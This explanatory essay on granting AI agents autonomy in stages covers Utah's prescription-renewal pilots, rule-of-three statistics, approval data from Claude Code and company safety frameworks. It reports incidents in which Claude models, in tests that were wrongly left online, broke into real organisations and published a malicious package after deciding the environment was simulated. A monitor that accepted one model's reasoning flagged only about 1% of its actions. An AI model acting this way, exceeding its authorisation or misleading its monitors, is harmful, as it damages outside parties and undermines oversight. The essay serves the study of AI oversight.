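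KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but such rings probably seldom arise between strong players. If a program wins 1,000 ordinary games in a row, we can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 0.3% of such games. This estimate doesn't apply to games against an opponent who is looking for the program's weakness.

In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the ring, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and tried a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea. Go favours defenders because the rules are fixed and a program can practise as often as needed. An agent that advises a government has far fewer chances to find its own blind spots before a rival does.

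### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

When a real test would be too dangerous, developers can test an agent in a simulated environment. The environment has to be sealed, so that nothing the agent does there causes harm outside. It should also be convincing, because an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in the real world.

In 2026, Anthropic found that a configuration error had left some of its tests of Claude models' hacking ability connected to the internet. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice computer, and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. In July, Anthropic reported that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August, it found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

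Anthropic first attributed the intrusions mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they saw was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

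The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Investigators restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the setting was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown individual results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

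The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but carried on in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. Anthropic found no attempt by any model to hide its actions and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

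Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise to compare its models. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. The result is hard to interpret because this time the model was right. A model that does harm only when it believes it is in a simulation might be safe in the real world, but not if it sometimes mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

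AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, described in OpenAI's system card, have the same limitation. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. Clear limits evidently helped, but the trials don't establish how Astra would behave with real targets.

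A supervisor therefore can't make a trial safe by telling the agent that it is in a trial. The supervisor has to close the connection to the outside whatever the agent believes, and AI companies have since tightened their containment. Judging the agent by its actions also helps. Anthropic tested a monitoring system on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the system flagged about half.

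## Granting autonomy in stages

When an agent has done well in a sealed test, its supervisor has to decide what to let it do next. Staged autonomy splits that decision into smaller ones. For each of them, the supervisor does four things:

1. She defines a scope, meaning the tasks and conditions in which the agent may work and the most damage a mistake there could do.
2. She collects evidence inside that scope while someone still reviews the agent's decisions.
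3. She fixes in advance what result would justify a wider scope.
4. She also fixes what result would narrow it again.

The chemist might let her agent choose the temperature of one familiar reaction, between 60 and 80 °C, in a small flask, with a technician approving every run. If the technician approves 300 runs in a row without a change, the agent may run that reaction alone. If the pressure ever exceeds 5 bar, the technician goes back to approving every run. The chemist should write down both numbers before the first run, because after 200 good runs and a busy month she will be tempted to settle for 200.

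Several published scales name the possible steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role the user still plays:

| Level | User's role | In the chemist's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She decides each step and the agent carries it out. |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent plan and work together, and either can take over from the other. |
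| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her knowledge and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it reaches a risky step, then asks for permission. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and she can watch it or stop it. |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a developer could run a very capable agent at level 1. But a single level for a whole agent is too coarse. The chemist could reasonably be an observer while the agent washes glassware and an operator when it handles an untried catalyst. A scale also doesn't specify how much evidence a supervisor needs before raising the agent's level.

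### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has put figures on that evidence. A clinician normally has to authorise prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lifts some of the state's licensing rules for 12 months so that Doctronic's AI system can renew prescriptions itself.

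The system's scope is narrow. It may renew prescriptions for any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must first check the patient's identity and old prescription, and ask about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

A similar agreement with a company called Legion covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce gives its pass marks:

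| Phase | Cases | Review by a physician | Agreement required of Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every case, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | More than 99% |
| Three | All later cases | A monthly sample (5–10% for Doctronic) | None given |

Doctronic's list of benchmarks includes agreement with physicians but gives no pass mark.

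The rules for narrowing the AI's autonomy are vaguer in both schemes. For example, Legion's system must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, but that rule applies only to individual cases. For the Doctronic pilot as a whole, the state can demand a plan when the company falls short, or end the agreement at any time for any reason. The state has already used its discretion once. One drug has come off Doctronic's list, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board.

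The early results show a problem with using agreement as the criterion. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, compared with Legion's 98%. But the State of Utah reports that the reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other.

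If two physicians agree on 91% of renewals, even a system that always sided with the majority of physicians would agree with a randomly chosen one at most about 95% of the time. No system could reliably pass a 98% threshold. How consistent supervisors are with one another therefore limits how strict an agreement threshold can be, and people tend to be less consistent about cases they understand poorly.

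About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Bruce (2026) describes in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* how the experiment had grown to four companies by October.

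### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks, independently each time, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, a statistician sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

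| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The chemist's 300 runs therefore can't rule out a failure rate as high as 1%, which is dangerous if a failure means an explosion. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a failure, or 82 years at one reaction a day. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and she would then need about 47,000 runs in total to reach 1 in 10,000.

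Utah's thresholds let Legion pass phase one with up to four disagreements in 250 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 3.6% on the true disagreement rate. A system that disagreed with physicians 3% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail phase two, since it would produce about 30 disagreements in 1,000 cases and the limit is nine, but by then the pharmacies would have filled those prescriptions.

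The rule applies only to failures that someone notices. If the technician notices one failure in five, the true bound is 15/n, not 3/n, and the chemist needs 150,000 clean runs instead of 30,000.

The bound on the failure rate also assumes that future tasks come from the same mixture as past ones. Suppose the agent has completed 30,000 familiar reactions without a failure, and the next stage is the same work except that one task in 100 uses an unfamiliar type of catalyst. The record is compatible with any failure rate on the new tasks, including 100%, so the overall bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Even if three of the 30,000 runs had used that type of catalyst, all successfully, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 63%.

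A new version of the agent raises the same difficulty, because the record belongs to the old one. So does a change in who reviews the work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, accordingly test the agent and its human reviewers as one system. Their method, developed at the company Scale AI, works like this:

1. An organisation chooses a task and the reliability it needs.
2. It uses one set of cases to find the cheapest rule for sending the agent's work to a person, such as "review everything below 80% confidence".
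3. It freezes that rule and tests it on cases that played no part in choosing it.
4. It deploys the agent under that rule only if the new cases statistically support the required reliability.

Freezing the rule prevents an organisation from trying 50 rules and reporting the one that happened to do best. In a trial on questions about hospital records, two models working alone were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first model's answers but only 29.6% of the second's, evidently because the second model's mistakes were easier to pick out.

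How much autonomy an agent should have therefore depends on whether its mistakes are easy to notice, as well as on how many it makes. But the trial used 750 cases with known answers, and Chatrath and colleagues assume that all cases come from one distribution. Nobody can run such a test on catalysts whose behaviour is unknown.

### What people approve

Most schemes begin with a person approving each action, and all later stages depend on that person paying attention. Anthropic has unusually detailed data on these approvals from its coding agent, Claude Code, which for a long time asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

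Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so many users had granted the highest level of autonomy without first collecting any evidence.

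To find out what people would miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automated check that tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Its published figures imply this breakdown:

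| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

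The study has limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk, and someone guarding her own company's database would probably look harder. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it was testing. Anyone who read the commands could also see that they were dangerous, whereas a supervisor working beyond her expertise could read a whole prompt, miss the danger and approve the command.

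Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Auto mode also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic warned that the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and still recommends that people review risky changes to live infrastructure themselves.

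Auto mode has a built-in rule for narrowing autonomy. If Claude Code can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user to decide. In the study, the same kind of reviewer caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Someone who has just seen three warnings may pay more attention, but the study didn't test this.

Reviewing plans may be a better use of people's attention than reviewing individual actions, since there are fewer plans and each affects more of the agent's work. We can't tell from how often users reject plans, because they may reject one over a matter of taste. The agent may also depart from a plan after users approve it.

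Experienced users seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching for trouble is sensible when the trouble is visible and an engineer can restore yesterday's version of the code, but it would be a poor way to supervise a chemical reaction that can go wrong without warning.

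### Supervisors who get out of practice

Giving an agent more autonomy can also make its supervisor less able to oversee it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in.

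Each increase in the agent's autonomy can make the supervisor a worse judge of the next one. A technician who stops choosing temperatures for a year may no longer notice a bad one. The rule for narrowing the agent's scope also becomes harder to use, because it depends on someone still being able to do the work.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important decisions and to design displays that help people catch up when they lose track of what an agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. The technician could, for instance, run a few reactions by hand each month and choose a temperature before seeing the agent's choice, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. A comprehension audit could test whether the technician still has the skill each time before the agent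 is given more autonomy.

Their work is a position paper with no new experiments, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from older automation and from tasks such as essay writing. It is still unclear how quickly the supervisors of agents lose their skills, and a scheme for granting autonomy would have to test supervisors to measure this.

### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that describes how its Claude models should think and behave, says the company will aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions when working alone, because stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Anthropic considers giving AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step. The constitution doesn't say how much evidence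 each extension of autonomy requires.

OpenAI ties its stages to what a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group of company leaders reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

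This framework adds restrictions at higher levels, whereas Utah removes them as the track record improves. The two approaches complement each other because a capability threshold indicates when the developer needs more evidence, and a track record can provide some of it.

OpenAI had to apply the stricter level in 2026. That September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, which it did for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

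OpenAI had already begun to slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, attributes the slowdown to early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This approach applies staged autonomy to training, with model size as the scope.

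A second pause followed when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the arrangement that came out of these events:

| Stage | Who can use the model | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed environments | No live internet access during frontier training |
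| Internal deployment | OpenAI's staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale |

A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the sealed environments for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

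The arrangement also relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long expected them in industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

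The chemist's safety case might claim that her agent will not burst the reactor. She could support the claim in two ways:

- The agent has completed 300 runs without exceeding the pressure limit.
- A relief valve opens at 8 bar, the vessel can withstand 20, and the agent has no control over the valve.

When the agent moves on to an untried catalyst, the evidence about the valve is a much better basis for the next stage than the agent's good behaviour in the last one. The valve works whether or not anybody understands why the pressure rose, as long as it can release gas faster than the reaction produces it. But the chemist still has to know that pressure is the danger, and a valve would do nothing about a toxic product.

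### Pressure to move on early

A company that writes its own stages can also hurry through them, since autonomy is valuable to it and caution costs money. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more changes to their code. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's extra monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs during development.

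The rules allow a company to give in to this pressure. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety group. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

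OpenAI's defenders can point out that it paused training and, in September, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay shows that a company can apply a criterion when doing so is expensive, but not what the criterion was, and an outsider couldn't have checked whether the model met it.

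In Utah, a state office with no financial stake in the result makes the decision, and injured patients can still sue the company. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and that financial motives must not override safety. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

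That answered the worry about phase one, but the board's point about missed assessments applies mainly to later phases. The state has since arranged an independent evaluation, which matters because the physicians behind the 91% figure worked for Doctronic.

Stages that begin at release would come too late to prevent some harms. In the incidents with misconfigured test environments, models broke into real organisations before anyone had decided to give them more autonomy. OpenAI's answer is to start the stages in training, with sealed environments and the power to stop a run. Training is the right place to start, but the first stage is then the hardest to justify because the agent has no record yet. The supervisor has to choose an environment in which even a badly behaved agent could do little damage, which again means relying on containment and the power to stop the run. A rule that narrows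 the agent's autonomy doesn't protect against a trap either, because, like Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty, it reacts only after a failure.

### Evidence from territory that people could judge

The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine doctors, objects to Utah's plan, arguing that agreement between the system and its reviewers does not by itself show that the system is safe to use without them. A refill request can give a physician a chance to notice a worsening condition. If the reviewing physicians see only what the system has recorded, they and the system may both miss it, and their agreement would count as success.

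Utah's scheme is still a fairly favourable case. The tasks stay the same from one phase to the next and only the amount of review changes, so a record from phase one is relevant to phase two. Physicians could also examine a random sample of patients in person to find out what the system and its reviewers had missed.

In frontier science, a supervisor may want to widen the agent's scope to a new kind of task, moving from familiar reactions to untried catalysts. The rule of three no longer applies then, because the tasks have changed. If she also reduces review because the agent has earned her trust, she loses her way of finding out that its record didn't carry over to the new tasks. She would do better to change one thing at a time. When the agent moves to new tasks, it should go back to full review, however good its record on the old ones.

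One reply to the objection is to take small steps. An agent could move from one catalyst to a close relative, as SafeOpt moves from one temperature to the next, and build a new record at each step. This again relies on similar catalysts behaving similarly, and it is slow. Ten steps with 300 clean runs each would take 3,000 runs, and the bound at the last step would still be 1%.

Another reply is that people can fully review actions they couldn't judge beforehand, as long as they can judge the results. An agent that proposes alloys could move to the next stage of autonomy based on the measured strength of its alloys, without a metallurgist having to predict that strength. But each stage would then last as long as the measurements take, and a company that gets a more capable agent every few months is unlikely to wait ten years for an ageing test.
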